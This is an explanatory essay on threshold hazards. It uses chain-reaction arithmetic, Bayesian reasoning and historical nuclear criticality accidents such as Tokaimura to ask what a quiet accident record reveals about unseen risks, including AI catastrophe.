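# Threshold hazards and what past events reveal about them

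## Hazards that switch on at a threshold

A threshold hazard is a danger that stays small or absent until some quantity passes a critical value, and then behaves in a new way. A nuclear chain reaction grows when each nucleus that splits causes, on average, more than one other to split. An epidemic can grow when each infected person infects more than one other. *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (2016) describes how a large part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, may respond in proportion to warming up to a critical point and then shift to a different state.

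The simplest example for defining the terms is a tank into which workers pour a uranium solution, a litre at a time. The mass of uranium in the tank is the control parameter, the slowly changing quantity that determines how the system behaves. The number of neutrons in the tank is the state variable, the quantity that responds. Neutrons are particles that split uranium nuclei, and each split releases more neutrons, which can injure the workers. The threshold is the mass at which the neutrons start to behave in a different way. Below it every burst of neutrons fades, and above it a burst can grow. A regime is a range of masses over which the neutrons behave in the same way.

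The threshold depends on more than mass. Neutrons escape more easily from a flat tray of solution than from a sphere, so the same amount of uranium can be safe in one container and dangerous in another. Enrichment, density and surroundings matter too. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) explains more generally that a single critical "point" assumes a very simplified system, and that with several drivers the boundary is a surface of many combinations of values.

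A threshold is also commonly called a "tipping point". *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008) traces the term to Morton Grodzins, who used it in 1957 for the share of non-white residents at which white residents began to leave an American neighbourhood. In ecology and climate science, the usual mechanism is what mathematicians call a bifurcation. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at rest in a valley that flattens as the control parameter changes and disappears at the critical value, so that the system has to move to another state. This picture assumes that the parameter changes very slowly. Hastings and colleagues note that a fast change can push an ecosystem out of a state that it would have kept under a slow one.

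### Chains and the factor k

When a slow neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases 2.42 neutrons on average. Many of these cause no further fission because they leak out or other material absorbs them. A larger body of uranium generally loses a smaller fraction of its neutrons through leakage, since neutrons arise throughout its volume but escape only at its surface. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that one fission causes. The system is subcritical when k is below one, critical when k equals one and supercritical when k is above one.

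The US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, which is used to teach reactor staff, illustrates the accounting with round numbers. A generation begins with 1,000 neutrons in a reactor core, and a few early fissions raise the number to 1,040. While the neutrons are still fast, 140 leak out. Uranium-238 captures 180 as they slow down, another 100 leak out, and materials other than fuel absorb 125. The fuel absorbs the remaining 495 and produces 1,000 new neutrons, so k is exactly one.

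If only the early leak changes and every later proportion stays the same, k falls to 0.95 when 185 neutrons escape instead of 140, and rises to 1.05 when 95 escape. Each generation multiplies the population by k, so over 100 generations a k of 0.95 shrinks it to 0.6% of its original size, while a k of 1.05 multiplies it about 130 times. The change is slower when k is closer to one. In DOE's example, where k is 1.002, 1,000 neutrons become only 1,105 after 50 generations. A system just past its threshold can therefore look almost steady for a while.

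When k is below one, every chain dies out. One starting fission causes k fissions on average, those cause k², and so on, so the average chain has 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) fissions, including the first. That average is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The same increase in k adds more fissions the closer k is to one.

Most chains are shorter than average, and a few are much longer. If the number of events that each event triggers follows a Poisson distribution, independently of the others, 61% of chains stop at the first event when k is 0.5, and 37% do when k is 0.99. At 0.99, more than half of chains contain only one or two events, and a small number of very long ones raise the mean to 100. An observer who had seen only three or four chains would often be unable to tell the two systems apart.

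Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic, with the reproduction number, R, in place of k. R is the average number of people whom one infected person infects, and R0 is its value when everybody else is still susceptible. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) gives the same formula for the mean size of an outbreak when R0 is below one. When R0 is above one, an outbreak that starts from a single case still dies out by chance with probability 1/R0, and if there are several initial cases, these probabilities multiply. With R0 at 1.05, a single case dies out 95% of the time. With R0 at 2, it dies out half the time, and ten separate cases all die out about once in a thousand. The chance of a runaway outbreak is therefore zero below the threshold and climbs gradually from zero above it. The possible size of an outbreak changes abruptly, because above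 the threshold, an outbreak that survives its first few generations will stop only when conditions change, for example when too few people are left to infect.

The vessel also contains neutrons from sources other than fission, which make the approach to the threshold visible. DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication Factor* gives the example of a source that adds 100 neutrons per generation to a reactor with k at 0.6. The population is 100, then 160, then 196, and it levels off at 250, which is the source multiplied by 1/(1 − k). With a source of 1,000 neutrons a second, DOE's *Effect Of Reactivity Changes On Subcritical Multiplication* puts the level at 2,500 a second when k is 0.6 and 71,400 when k is 0.986. Both levels are in the safe regime, although the second is almost thirty times the first.

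Real chains are less uniform than this, and the formula extends to them more easily than the simple idea of an average does. In an invented example, an infected child infects on average 0.8 children and 0.2 adults, and an infected adult infects 0.1 children and 0.3 adults. These four numbers form a matrix with one column for each infecting type. *Directed Cascades Generate New Critical Universality Classes* (2026) gives the exact expected total for any such case, which is found by subtracting the matrix from the identity matrix, inverting the result and adding up the column for the type that started the chain. An outbreak that begins with a child averages 7.5 cases, and one that begins with an adult averages 2.5. The whole system still has one threshold, where the matrix's largest growth factor (its spectral radius) reaches one. In this example that factor is about 0.84.

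An average k is more misleading when k fluctuates over time. The paper *Noise can lead to exponential epidemic spreading despite $R_0$ below one* (2021) shows that an approximate calculation can put a noisy process below its threshold when a more detailed one puts it above. Suppose k is either 1.3 or 0.6, with equal chance, and keeps its value for ten generations at a time. Its average is 0.95, apparently subcritical. Yet ten generations at 1.3 multiply a population almost 14 times and ten at 0.6 nearly wipe it out, so the expected size grows about sevenfold every ten generations. Most histories of such a system still end in extinction, because the growth in one good spell does not make up for the decline in one bad one. Whether the system is above its threshold therefore depends on whether the threshold is defined by expected size, as in the 2021 paper, or by the typical history.

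### Heavy tails, steady growth and sudden inventions

Many disasters that follow a quiet period involve no threshold. An insurer may have small fire losses for thirty years and then one enormous year because losses follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large events are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. *Dragon-kings* (2012) describes the usual view that small and extreme events belong to one population and share one mechanism, and that a catastrophe is a small event that kept growing. On that view, no control parameter changed before the enormous year. Losses that large were equally possible in every quiet year, and a longer record would contain more years like it.

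The physicist Didier Sornette thinks this reading misses some extremes. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), he gave the name "dragon-kings" to outliers that occur alongside a heavy-tailed mass of smaller events but come from a mechanism the smaller events do not reveal, often one close to a tipping point. He found candidates in six kinds of data, including epileptic seizures, financial losses and the cracking of materials. According to *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), such events need an extra amplifying mechanism that may be present only some of the time. They happen more often than the distribution of smaller events would suggest, but are hard to tell from ordinary large events. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) reports that warnings based on this approach came before the 2006 peak in US house prices and before major falls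 in Chinese shares. The forecasters are reporting their own successes, which would be stronger evidence if accompanied by a count of false alarms.

Size alone is not enough to tell whether an extreme event came from a changed regime. In the chain process with k fixed at 0.99, chain sizes vary enormously even though nothing has crossed a threshold. A heavy tail can therefore come from a system that is close to a threshold, and some systems seem to settle there on their own.

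Exponential growth can also look like a switch. Water lilies that double their cover every day and fill a pond on day thirty cover only about a thousandth of it on day twenty, so the pond seems to fill suddenly. But anyone who measured the lilies on days five and six could have worked out when the pond would fill, because they were already growing at the same rate. Measurements from a subcritical vessel don't reveal any such growth. A burst of neutrons there shrinks by a constant fraction each generation, and extrapolating that trend gives an ever smaller burst. A chain process does grow exponentially above its threshold, which is probably why people confuse the two, but below the threshold it shrinks, whereas the lilies grew from the start.

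Nuclear weapons can lead people to confuse a threshold with a sudden technological advance. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of artificial intelligence, separated the two in a pair of short essays. Grace (2015) writes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that in 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent. *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) equates this advance with about 6,000 years of earlier progress, and AI Impacts later put the figure at about 7,000 in *AI Timelines*. The threshold is the critical mass, at which a pile of uranium changes abruptly from nearly inert to extremely reactive. Some writers have this threshold in mind when they compare nuclear physics with AI that improves itself.

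Grace argues that the critical mass of uranium does not explain the jump in the power of weapons. A small lump of uranium does nothing, which might explain why no weak nuclear bombs came first, but nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until fission was discovered in 1938, less than seven years before the first detonation. Even if weapons had improved smoothly over those years, they would have gained about a thousand years of ordinary progress every year. Chemical explosives were also already based on chain reactions. She attributes the jump to the move from chemical to nuclear energy, two natural sources of very different strength with nothing in between. The argument is persuasive for explosive power, and it shows how a threshold differs in practice from a technological advance. One system crosses a threshold as its control parameter changes, and can be brought back below it,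 for example by lowering the mass in a vessel, whereas a technological advance improves the best device that anyone knows how to build and can't be reversed by adjusting one system.

AI Impacts' *Historical Continuity of Progress* lists ten technological jumps that each equaled more than a hundred years of progress at the previous rate, along with 53 smaller ones. The list came from a search for jumps, so it shows that they happen, but not how often a given technology will have one.

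People usually estimate the chance of an accident from its base rate, which is how often it has happened per opportunity in the past. Two spills in 1,000 pours of uranium solution suggest a 0.2% chance of a spill at the next pour. This estimate assumes that the next pour is of the same kind as the earlier ones. If the next pour takes the vessel past its critical mass, the absence of self-sustaining chain reactions in the 1,000 earlier pours can't be used to estimate the chance of one now, because those pours all stayed below that threshold. A log of neutron counts from the same pours, however, would have shown a steady rise.

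## What a record of past events can say about an unseen threshold

The uranium tank suggests an argument that applies to any hazard nobody has yet seen, including a catastrophe caused by advanced AI. It goes like this:

1. Some hazards change regime at a threshold.
2. Below the threshold, the record of events looks the same whether the threshold is near or far.
3. AI may have such a threshold.
4. So a mild record of AI accidents does not lower the probability of a catastrophe.

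Chain processes are enough to establish premise 1. Premise 3 is open. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases its safety plan on the assumption that ordinary scaling will not produce a large jump in ability, but it allows a significant chance of one if AI becomes expert at AI research. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) models the premise mathematically. In its model, a property of an AI system, such as its degree of misalignment, stays near zero until a parameter passes a critical value and then jumps. The model assumes the jump, so it is not evidence that real AI systems have one.

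The conclusion depends mostly on premise 2, which is true of some records and false of others.

### Evidence that is equally likely either way

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses:

odds after the record = odds before the record × P(record if near) / P(record if far)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that workers have never put more than 60 units of uranium into a tank. On one hypothesis the critical mass is 65 units, and on the other it is 500. A log with no chain reactions is certain on both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is one and the odds stay the same, however many pours the log records.

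This holds exactly only if nothing in the log depends on the distance to the threshold. A log that included the size of each small chain of fissions would depend on it, because chains stop at their first fission more often when k is low. Under the Poisson assumption used earlier, ten chains in a row that all stopped at their first fission would be about 134 times as likely with k at 0.5 as with k at 0.99. So, at least for a chain process, Premise 2 is true of a list of disasters but not of a detailed list of small events.

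The log also rules out every threshold in the range the workers have already covered, provided that a crossing would have been obvious. If the critical mass had been 40 units, for example, they would have found out. But a record without a crossing can't show whether the threshold is 65 units or 500.

### Base rates assume that the conditions stay the same

Two simple methods estimate the chance of an accident from a record without one. Laplace's rule puts the chance of failure at the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s failures in n trials. After 1,000 safe pours, it gives 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. The "rule of three" gives an upper limit. If each pour had an accident probability of p, all 1,000 would be safe with probability (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. After n safe trials, statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the probability is below 3/n, in this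 case 0.3%.

Both methods assume that every pour has the same unknown p and that the outcome of one pour does not affect another. They work well for estimating the chance that a worker drops a flask. Like the simple base rate, they fail for a pour that takes the tank to a mass the workers have never used.

Tests of AI systems raise the same problem when test conditions differ from conditions of use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 79% of the benchmarks it surveys rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures, and recommends calling such figures observed frequencies instead of probabilities. In its example, a model refused more than 80% of harmful requests in every category. Adjusted for how often real users make each kind of request, the estimated exposure was about 7 in 100,000 queries for hateful or toxic content and more than 1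 in 100 for violence and extremism.

A forecaster who uses a base rate has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases assumed to resemble the new one. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contends that human extinction caused by AI has no usable reference class. The essay contrasts it with asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how impact energy relates to frequency, so they can estimate how often a large impact occurs without having seen one. This extrapolation works because small and large asteroids obey the same physics, and it would fail if large ones came from a separate regime.

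Freitas Groff (2023) used several reference classes to estimate a starting probability that artificial general intelligence will cause extinction by 2070. The estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes were chosen and combined. This wide range supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that reference classes can't justify any particular figure, though Freitas Groff sees it as a non-speculative reason for concern.

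### Raising the parameter toward an unknown threshold

Pouring usually raises the control parameter by degrees, which makes the problem more specific. Let T be the unknown threshold, and suppose that the parameter has reached x without a crossing. The chance that the next increase of d crosses the threshold is

P(T < x + d, given T > x) = [P(T > x) − P(T > x + d)] / P(T > x)

The answer depends on the prior, the probability someone assigns to each possible value of T before the parameter starts to rise. With x at 60 and d at 5, a uniform prior between 0 and 100 gives 5/40, or 12.5%. An exponential prior with a mean of 50 gives 1 − e^(−5/50), or 9.5%. A Pareto prior with exponent 1, under which P(T > x) is proportional to 1/x, gives 5/65, or 7.7%.

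These numbers are not far apart, but they move in different directions as the parameter rises:

| Level reached safely | Uniform, 0 to 100 | Exponential, mean 50 | Pareto, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.3% | 9.5% | 20.0% |
| 60 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 7.7% |
| 90 | 50.0% | 9.5% | 5.3% |

Under all three priors, a safe step rules out thresholds below the level reached. Under the uniform prior, each safe step makes the next one more dangerous, because the same total probability is spread over a shorter remaining range. Each safe step leaves the risk of the next one unchanged under the exponential prior and lowers it under the Pareto prior.

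A uniform prior suits someone who is sure that a threshold lies below some ceiling. Someone who doesn't know even the threshold's order of magnitude is better served by a Pareto prior, since after any safe climb it gives an even chance that the level can safely double again. We can't tell from the record which of them is right, because they disagree about levels that nobody has reached.

Laplace's rule implicitly assumes a prior of this kind. If the climb to 60 counts as twelve safe trials of 5 units each, the rule gives a 1/14, or 7.1%, chance of crossing the threshold on the thirteenth, close to the Pareto answer. This happens because the rule treats every value of p as equally likely at the start. The chance of surviving n steps is then 1/(n + 1), which falls off much as a Pareto prior does. Anyone who applies a base rate to a rising parameter has therefore assumed, perhaps without noticing,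 that further steps become safer.

Tsur and Zemel's *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events* models how a planner should manage a resource, such as the water in a lake, that people extract and an ecosystem needs. The ecosystem collapses if the stock falls to a critical level. A planner who knows that level stays above it, however large or small the loss from a collapse would be. If the level is unknown, the planner faces a hazard, h(S) = f(S)/F(S), where F(S) is the probability that the critical level is at or below S and f(S) is the corresponding probability density. The hazard measures the risk that a small further fall in the stock will cause a collapse, given that none has happened so far.

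The planner can still remove all of this risk by keeping the stock at or above its present level. Tsur and Zemel find that the single best stock of the ordinary problem therefore becomes an interval of stocks at which it is best to stay put. Inside the interval, further extraction is not worth the danger, and letting the lake refill would add no safety, because the present level is already known to be safe. The planner also learns nothing about the threshold by staying put. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) makes the point for reserves in general that only a new minimum gives information about the location of the tipping point, and that reaching a new minimum risks crossing it.

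Staying put doesn't help against every kind of event. Tsur and Zemel distinguish two kinds of collapse. One depends only on how much people extract. Weather or disease can trigger the other at any time, and no policy is completely safe against it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes a similar distinction for AI between the "step hazard" of building a more capable system and the "state hazard" of keeping a system of a given capability in use. Slower progress spreads the same step hazard over more months and adds state hazard, while a pause stops the step hazard but leaves the state hazard. Gan takes the size of these hazards from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model shows how the risks would add up but isn't evidence of how large they are.

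The best-known application is to climate. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger 2012) assumes that warming beyond an unknown temperature permanently changes the climate system. Its prior for this threshold is uniform between the highest temperature so far and 4.27°C of warming. Once warming has reached 2°C, another 0.1°C therefore has a 4.4% chance of crossing the threshold, and at 3°C the chance is 7.9%. The possibility of tipping raises the best carbon tax for 2015 from about $10 a tonne of carbon dioxide to as much as $14, and lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C. The published version, *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger 2014), adds that the effect on the tax grows over time.

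These results depend heavily on the prior. When Lemoine and Traeger lower the upper limit of the uniform distribution to 3°C, the tax rises to as much as $16.50. When they raise the limit toward 9°C, the best policy approaches the one for a world without tipping points. They call such distributions "guesstimates". The climate also responds slowly to emissions, so a government can't hold the temperature at the highest level known to be safe the way a planner can hold the level of a lake. Past emissions may carry the temperature across a threshold even after carbon dioxide concentrations have stopped rising.

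All of this assumes that a crossing is noticeable at once. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, crossing the threshold changes nothing visible but starts a constant risk of catastrophe, so a quiet period can come after a crossing as well as before one. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 50% chance that the threshold has already been crossed, and that the risk beyond it is 10% a year. The paper's formula lowers that 50% to 47.5% after one quiet year and to 4.7% after thirty. A long quiet spell at a constant level is therefore good evidence that the level is safe, whereas survival just after a fast rise is almost no evidence.

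### What a quiet record leaves open

If a quiet record is equally likely whether or not a threshold lies just ahead, the likelihood ratio is one, and the record is not evidence for or against the threshold. Someone who gave the threshold a probability of 1 in 1,000 before seeing the record should give it the same probability afterwards. Examples of disasters that followed calm periods don't change this, because calm periods also precede more calm.

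People who start with different probabilities should keep disagreeing if the evidence doesn't distinguish between their views, and forecasters do seem to behave this way. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the forecasters, and the organisers noted that few people had changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates mostly reflect beliefs people already held.

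The conclusion of the four-part argument is nevertheless too strong if it means that a quiet record has no bearing on whether a catastrophe will ever happen. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that there is no threshold and spreads the other 50% evenly between 0 and 100. Reaching 60 safely eliminates more than half of the possible thresholds, so the chance that one exists falls from 50% to 29%, which makes an eventual catastrophe considerably less likely. But the chance of crossing a threshold in the next step of 5 units rises from 2.5% at the start to 3.6%, because each remaining possibility is now more likely. The argument is therefore right that a quiet record needn't make the next step safer.

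### Counting disasters and measuring the system

A count of disasters is usually the least informative kind of record about a threshold. In a subcritical tank with a steady neutron source, the neutron level can climb almost thirtyfold while no accidents occur. The difference between these two records matters in cases such as the nuclear fuel plant at Tokaimura, Japan, where a chain reaction began in 1999 after uneventful handling. Some systems without chain reactions also show measurable signs, such as recovering more slowly from small disturbances as they near a tipping point.

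For AI, the largest collections of evidence are counts of incidents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the AI Incident Database, which documents over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Including near misses makes the database more useful than a list of disasters alone. The cases are good evidence about the harms that current systems cause, but weak evidence about a regime that no system has entered.

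Comparing cyberattacks with biological attacks illustrates the gap between counts and measurements. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), analysts of cyber risk can draw on databases of software flaws, breach reports, and test networks in which AI models attempt multi-step attacks, so they can check their estimates against data and correct them. Successful sophisticated biological attacks have a base rate of effectively zero in the modern era. Analysts of biological risk have to estimate how likely a hypothetical attacker is to succeed at a given step, and they have no observations yet that could show an estimate is wrong. A base rate of zero may mean that the steps are very hard or that few capable people have tried, and these two explanations have different implications if AI makes the steps easier.

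Analysts of AI catastrophe more broadly are in a similar position. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes their work as hard to use for setting limits on risk because it is mostly qualitative, precedents are few, and analysts disagree about both the scenarios and the numbers.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of people who disagree about AI risk, includes the argument that catastrophe is not imminent because progress in AI is narrow and gradual, with no visible path to a sudden leap. The measured pace of progress is the sceptics' best evidence, and it is better than a clean accident record because it concerns the technology itself. But a steady rise doesn't show how close a threshold is. When a worker pours fissile solution into a tank at a constant rate, the mass rises steadily right up to the critical value, while the neutron count responds more strongly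 to each litre as the threshold gets closer. Gradual progress in AI is reassuring only to the extent that someone knows which quantity corresponds to the neutron count and has measured how it responds.

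## Nuclear criticality and the accidents that followed uneventful handling

A worker can push a tank of uranium solution past its threshold without adding any uranium, because k depends on enrichment, shape, water and surroundings as well as mass. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes 60 accidental chain reactions, most of them in the United States and Russia. These cases give an idea of how strongly each factor affects k.

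Enrichment is the percentage of uranium that is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. A plant at Electrostal, near Moscow, converted 2% enriched uranium for about a year. In October 1965 it switched to 6.5%, and 12 days after the restart a chain reaction began in its vacuum system, where uranium oxide had collected because one filter was missing and another fitted badly. The same leak of 2% enriched uranium would almost certainly have stayed subcritical.

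Water can make criticality easier to reach because its hydrogen slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 and plutonium much more readily than fast ones. About 600 grams of plutonium can go critical in solution, while a 6.2 kg ball of solid plutonium at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, stayed subcritical on its own. Too much water has the opposite effect, since hydrogen also absorbs neutrons. Below about 7 grams of plutonium per litre, a solution can't sustain a chain reaction in a vessel of any size.

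Shape determines how easily neutrons escape. In December 1958 a tank at Los Alamos held a plutonium-rich layer of solvent 203 mm thick, floating on a weaker solution. The layer would have gone critical at 210 mm. When an operator switched on the stirrer, the liquid heaped up in the middle and passed the threshold in about a second. The operator, who was looking into the tank, died 36 hours later. Designers therefore prefer tall, narrow vessels, a shape known as "favourable geometry", because neutrons escape from them too easily to sustain a chain reaction.

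Objects around fissile material can reflect escaping neutrons back into it. In August 1945 a Los Alamos experimenter was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2 kg plutonium ball. His neutron counters showed that the last brick would make the assembly supercritical, so he began to pull it away, but it slipped from his hand and fell onto the pile. He pushed it off at once but died from the radiation 28 days later.

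### Delayed and prompt criticality

Nearly all the neutrons from a fission are "prompt", meaning they appear almost instantly. In uranium-235, radioactive fragments release the other 0.65% or so between a fraction of a second and more than a minute later. When k is between 1 and about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can't keep the chain reaction going by themselves, so it grows only as fast as the delayed ones arrive. Physicists call the lower limit delayed criticality and the upper limit prompt criticality. Above the upper limit, the chain reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, and the number of fissions can multiply many times over in a small fraction of a second.

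Specialists divide the gap between delayed and prompt criticality into 100 "cents". In 1997, uranium deposits that had built up over years in two tanks at Novosibirsk, Russia, caused six bursts in a little over a day. McLaughlin and colleagues report that the first burst, at 67 cents, doubled in power every 1.5 seconds. The second, at 9 cents, doubled every 77 seconds, and the third, at 5 cents, every 147 seconds. The corresponding values of k are roughly 1.004, 1.0006 and 1.0003. Reactor operators work near the bottom of this range, where they have time to react.

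In a wide, shallow tank at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1956, only about 1 mm of liquid depth separated delayed from prompt criticality. A sheet of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, dropped into the tank to shut the experiment down, but it probably made waves that briefly gathered the liquid into a shape well above prompt criticality.

A burst in a solution usually limits itself. The liquid heats up, expands and fills with gas bubbles, which lets more neutrons escape and brings k below one. The reaction can start again once the bubbles leave and the liquid cools. McLaughlin and colleagues compare the effects on people and the environment to those of a small chemical explosion on a laboratory bench, which is deadly for someone standing next to it.

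### What the 60 accidents had in common

Of the 60 accidents, 38 happened in research reactors or in experiments where specialists deliberately approached criticality, often from behind shielding. The other 22 happened in process plants, which dissolve, purify and convert uranium and plutonium. Managers intend k to stay well below one, and workers may stand within arm's length of the vessels. Twenty-one of these accidents involved solutions or slurries, and one involved metal ingots. None of the 22 occurred during storage or transport. They killed nine people, and three survivors lost limbs.

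Process plants reported no criticality accidents in roughly their first decade of handling large quantities of fissile material. Around 1960, both the United States and the Soviet Union were having about one a year, and the rate later fell to about one in ten years. McLaughlin and colleagues link the rise to larger production without a matching increase in attention to safety. They attribute the fall partly to better vessels. By 1968, Soviet plants had replaced more than 95% of the vessels with an unsafe shape. An analyst who estimated the risk from the base rate in 1952 would have found no accidents, even though the worst years were about to begin.

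All 22 process accidents had several causes. In each, human actions were the dominant cause, and supervisors, senior managers and regulators shared responsibility. Equipment failure played a small part or none, and no accident resulted from a specialist's faulty calculation. Many occurred during unusual operations, although the reviewers consider 22 cases too few to support a strong conclusion about this. The review covers only accidents, so it can't show how often the same actions caused no accident.

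At Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, a recovery plant washed traces of uranium out of used solvent. Workers first did this by shaking the solvent by hand in narrow 11-litre bottles. In July 1964 a supervisor allowed an operator to use a tank 457 mm wide for solvent containing no more than 800 parts per million of uranium. Over about a week, two operators each washed 10 to 12 bottles of solvent in this tank without trouble. On 24 July one of them picked up an identical bottle that held a concentrated solution, with 2.8 kg of uranium instead of the usual few grams. The bottle had been correctly labelled, but investigators later found the label on the floor. The tank went critical when he had poured in nearly all of the solution, and he died 49 hours later.

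The accident at Windscale, England, in 1970 developed much more slowly. Workers moved plutonium solution through a transfer vessel in 50-litre batches. Each batch held about 300 grams of plutonium, half the smallest amount that can go critical, and its concentration was also too low. But about 39 litres of solvent had been trapped in the vessel for months, perhaps two years, and drew a little plutonium out of every batch. By August the solvent held more than 2 kg. At the end of one transfer, the liquids settled for a few seconds into their most reactive arrangement, and a short burst set off the alarms. The two people in the plant received only small doses. The trap that held the solvent in place was a safety feature, installed to stop contamination from flowing backwards. McLaughlin and colleagues cite the case to show why it is impractical to calculate the probability of such accidents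 for a specific process.

More than twenty safe washes at Wood River Junction gave no evidence that washing a bottle with over two hundred times as much uranium would be safe. The batches at Windscale looked alike, but the vessel was closer to criticality each time one was added. In both places the workers had good reason to think they were repeating something that had worked.

### Tokaimura, 1999

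JCO, a subsidiary of Sumitomo Metal Mining, ran a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan. Two of its buildings handled uranium enriched to 5% or less for commercial reactors. A third, much smaller building occasionally handled special orders for uranium enriched to as much as 20%. In September 1999 three workers there were preparing uranium enriched to 18.8% for Joyo, an experimental reactor.

JCO's licence required workers to dissolve uranium powder in a dissolution tank, move the solution into tall, narrow storage columns, and fill bottles from there. At this enrichment they could handle no more than 2.4 kg of uranium per batch. JCO had changed the procedure so that workers dissolved the powder in 10-litre steel buckets, which saved about an hour. According to *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, the company made this change three years before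 the accident without the regulators' permission.

The workers then made a second, more dangerous change. They skipped the columns and poured the solution into a precipitation tank, which was 450 mm wide and could hold about 100 litres. Filling bottles from the columns was awkward because the tap was only about 10 cm above the floor, while the tank had a stirrer and was easy to empty. Cooling water in a jacket around the tank's lower half reflected neutrons back into the solution.

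The World Nuclear Association reports that the workers had used this method many times with uranium enriched to less than 5%, and didn't understand what enrichment to 18.8% would change. At 5% enrichment, 16.6 kg of uranium contains 0.83 kg of uranium-235, compared with 3.1 kg at 18.8%.

On 29 September the workers dissolved four batches and poured them into the tank through a funnel. The next morning they added the fifth and sixth. At about 10:35, near the end of the seventh pour, the radiation alarms went off. The tank then held about 16.6 kg of uranium, according to *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee*, which Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission published in December 1999.

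The reaction began with a sharp burst and continued at a lower level for about 20 hours. JCO's licence described a criticality accident as not credible, so the plant had no alarm system designed for one, and experts had to bring neutron detectors from nearby institutes. The town's mayor advised residents within 350 metres to leave. Early the next morning, teams working outside the building opened the pipes of the cooling jacket. Part of the water drained out, and the power fell to about a quarter of its previous level. When they forced out the rest with argon gas, the reaction stopped, although all the uranium was still in the tank. They then added boric acid, which absorbs neutrons, to keep the reaction from restarting.

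The worker who held the funnel died 82 days after the accident, and the one who poured died after 210 days. Their estimated doses were 16 to 20 and 6 to 10 gray-equivalent, and a dose of 8 to 10 is fatal whatever care a patient receives. The third worker, at a desk a few metres away, survived. The Nuclear Safety Commission identified the use of the precipitation tank as the direct cause. It also blamed JCO's management and poor training, and regulators for not checking that the company was following its own safety rules.

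The workers could not have predicted the accident from the six safe pours, which showed that the critical mass in that tank was above 14.4 kg, but not how far above. Any record in which the threshold was never crossed has the same limit. The earlier work with low-enriched uranium was even less relevant, since its threshold was much higher. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 8 chance of an accident on the seventh pour after six safe ones. Anyone who also counted the earlier pours as trials would have calculated a smaller chance and been more misled.

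### The inverse-multiplication plot

Another kind of measurement could have located the threshold in advance. In a subcritical vessel with a steady neutron source, the inverse of the neutron level is proportional to 1 − k, so it falls to zero as the vessel becomes critical. An operator can count the neutrons after each addition, divide the first count by the latest one, and plot the result against mass. Extending the line to zero gives an estimate of the critical mass.

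In the tank described earlier, workers had never put more than 60 units of uranium, and the critical mass could be either 65 or 500. The table assumes that k rises in proportion to mass and that a counter reads 100 per minute when only the source is present.

| Uranium in tank | Count if critical at 65 | Inverse | Count if critical at 500 | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 |
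| 20 | 144 | 0.69 | 104 | 0.96 |
| 40 | 260 | 0.38 | 109 | 0.92 |
| 60 | 1,300 | 0.08 | 114 | 0.88 |

The counts for the two cases differ clearly by the second addition. In the first case, the inverse count falls by about 0.31 for every 20 units added, so after 40 units another 25 will bring it to zero, the point of criticality. In the second case, it falls by 0.04 for every 20 units, so the critical mass is another 460 units away. Random scatter makes it hard to tell a single count of 104 from one of 109, but counting for 100 times as long would separate them.

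The same calculation can be applied to Tokaimura. If k had risen in proportion to mass and reached one at 16.5 kg, the inverse would have been 0.42 after the fourth batch, 0.27 after the fifth and 0.13 after the sixth, and the seventh would have taken it below zero. Real values would differ, because k doesn't rise in a straight line as a tank fills. But the neutron level would have roughly tripled between the fourth batch and the sixth, and the solution stood in the tank overnight after the fourth, long enough for a careful count. Nobody there had a neutron source or a counter, so this is a calculation of what they could have seen with that equipment.

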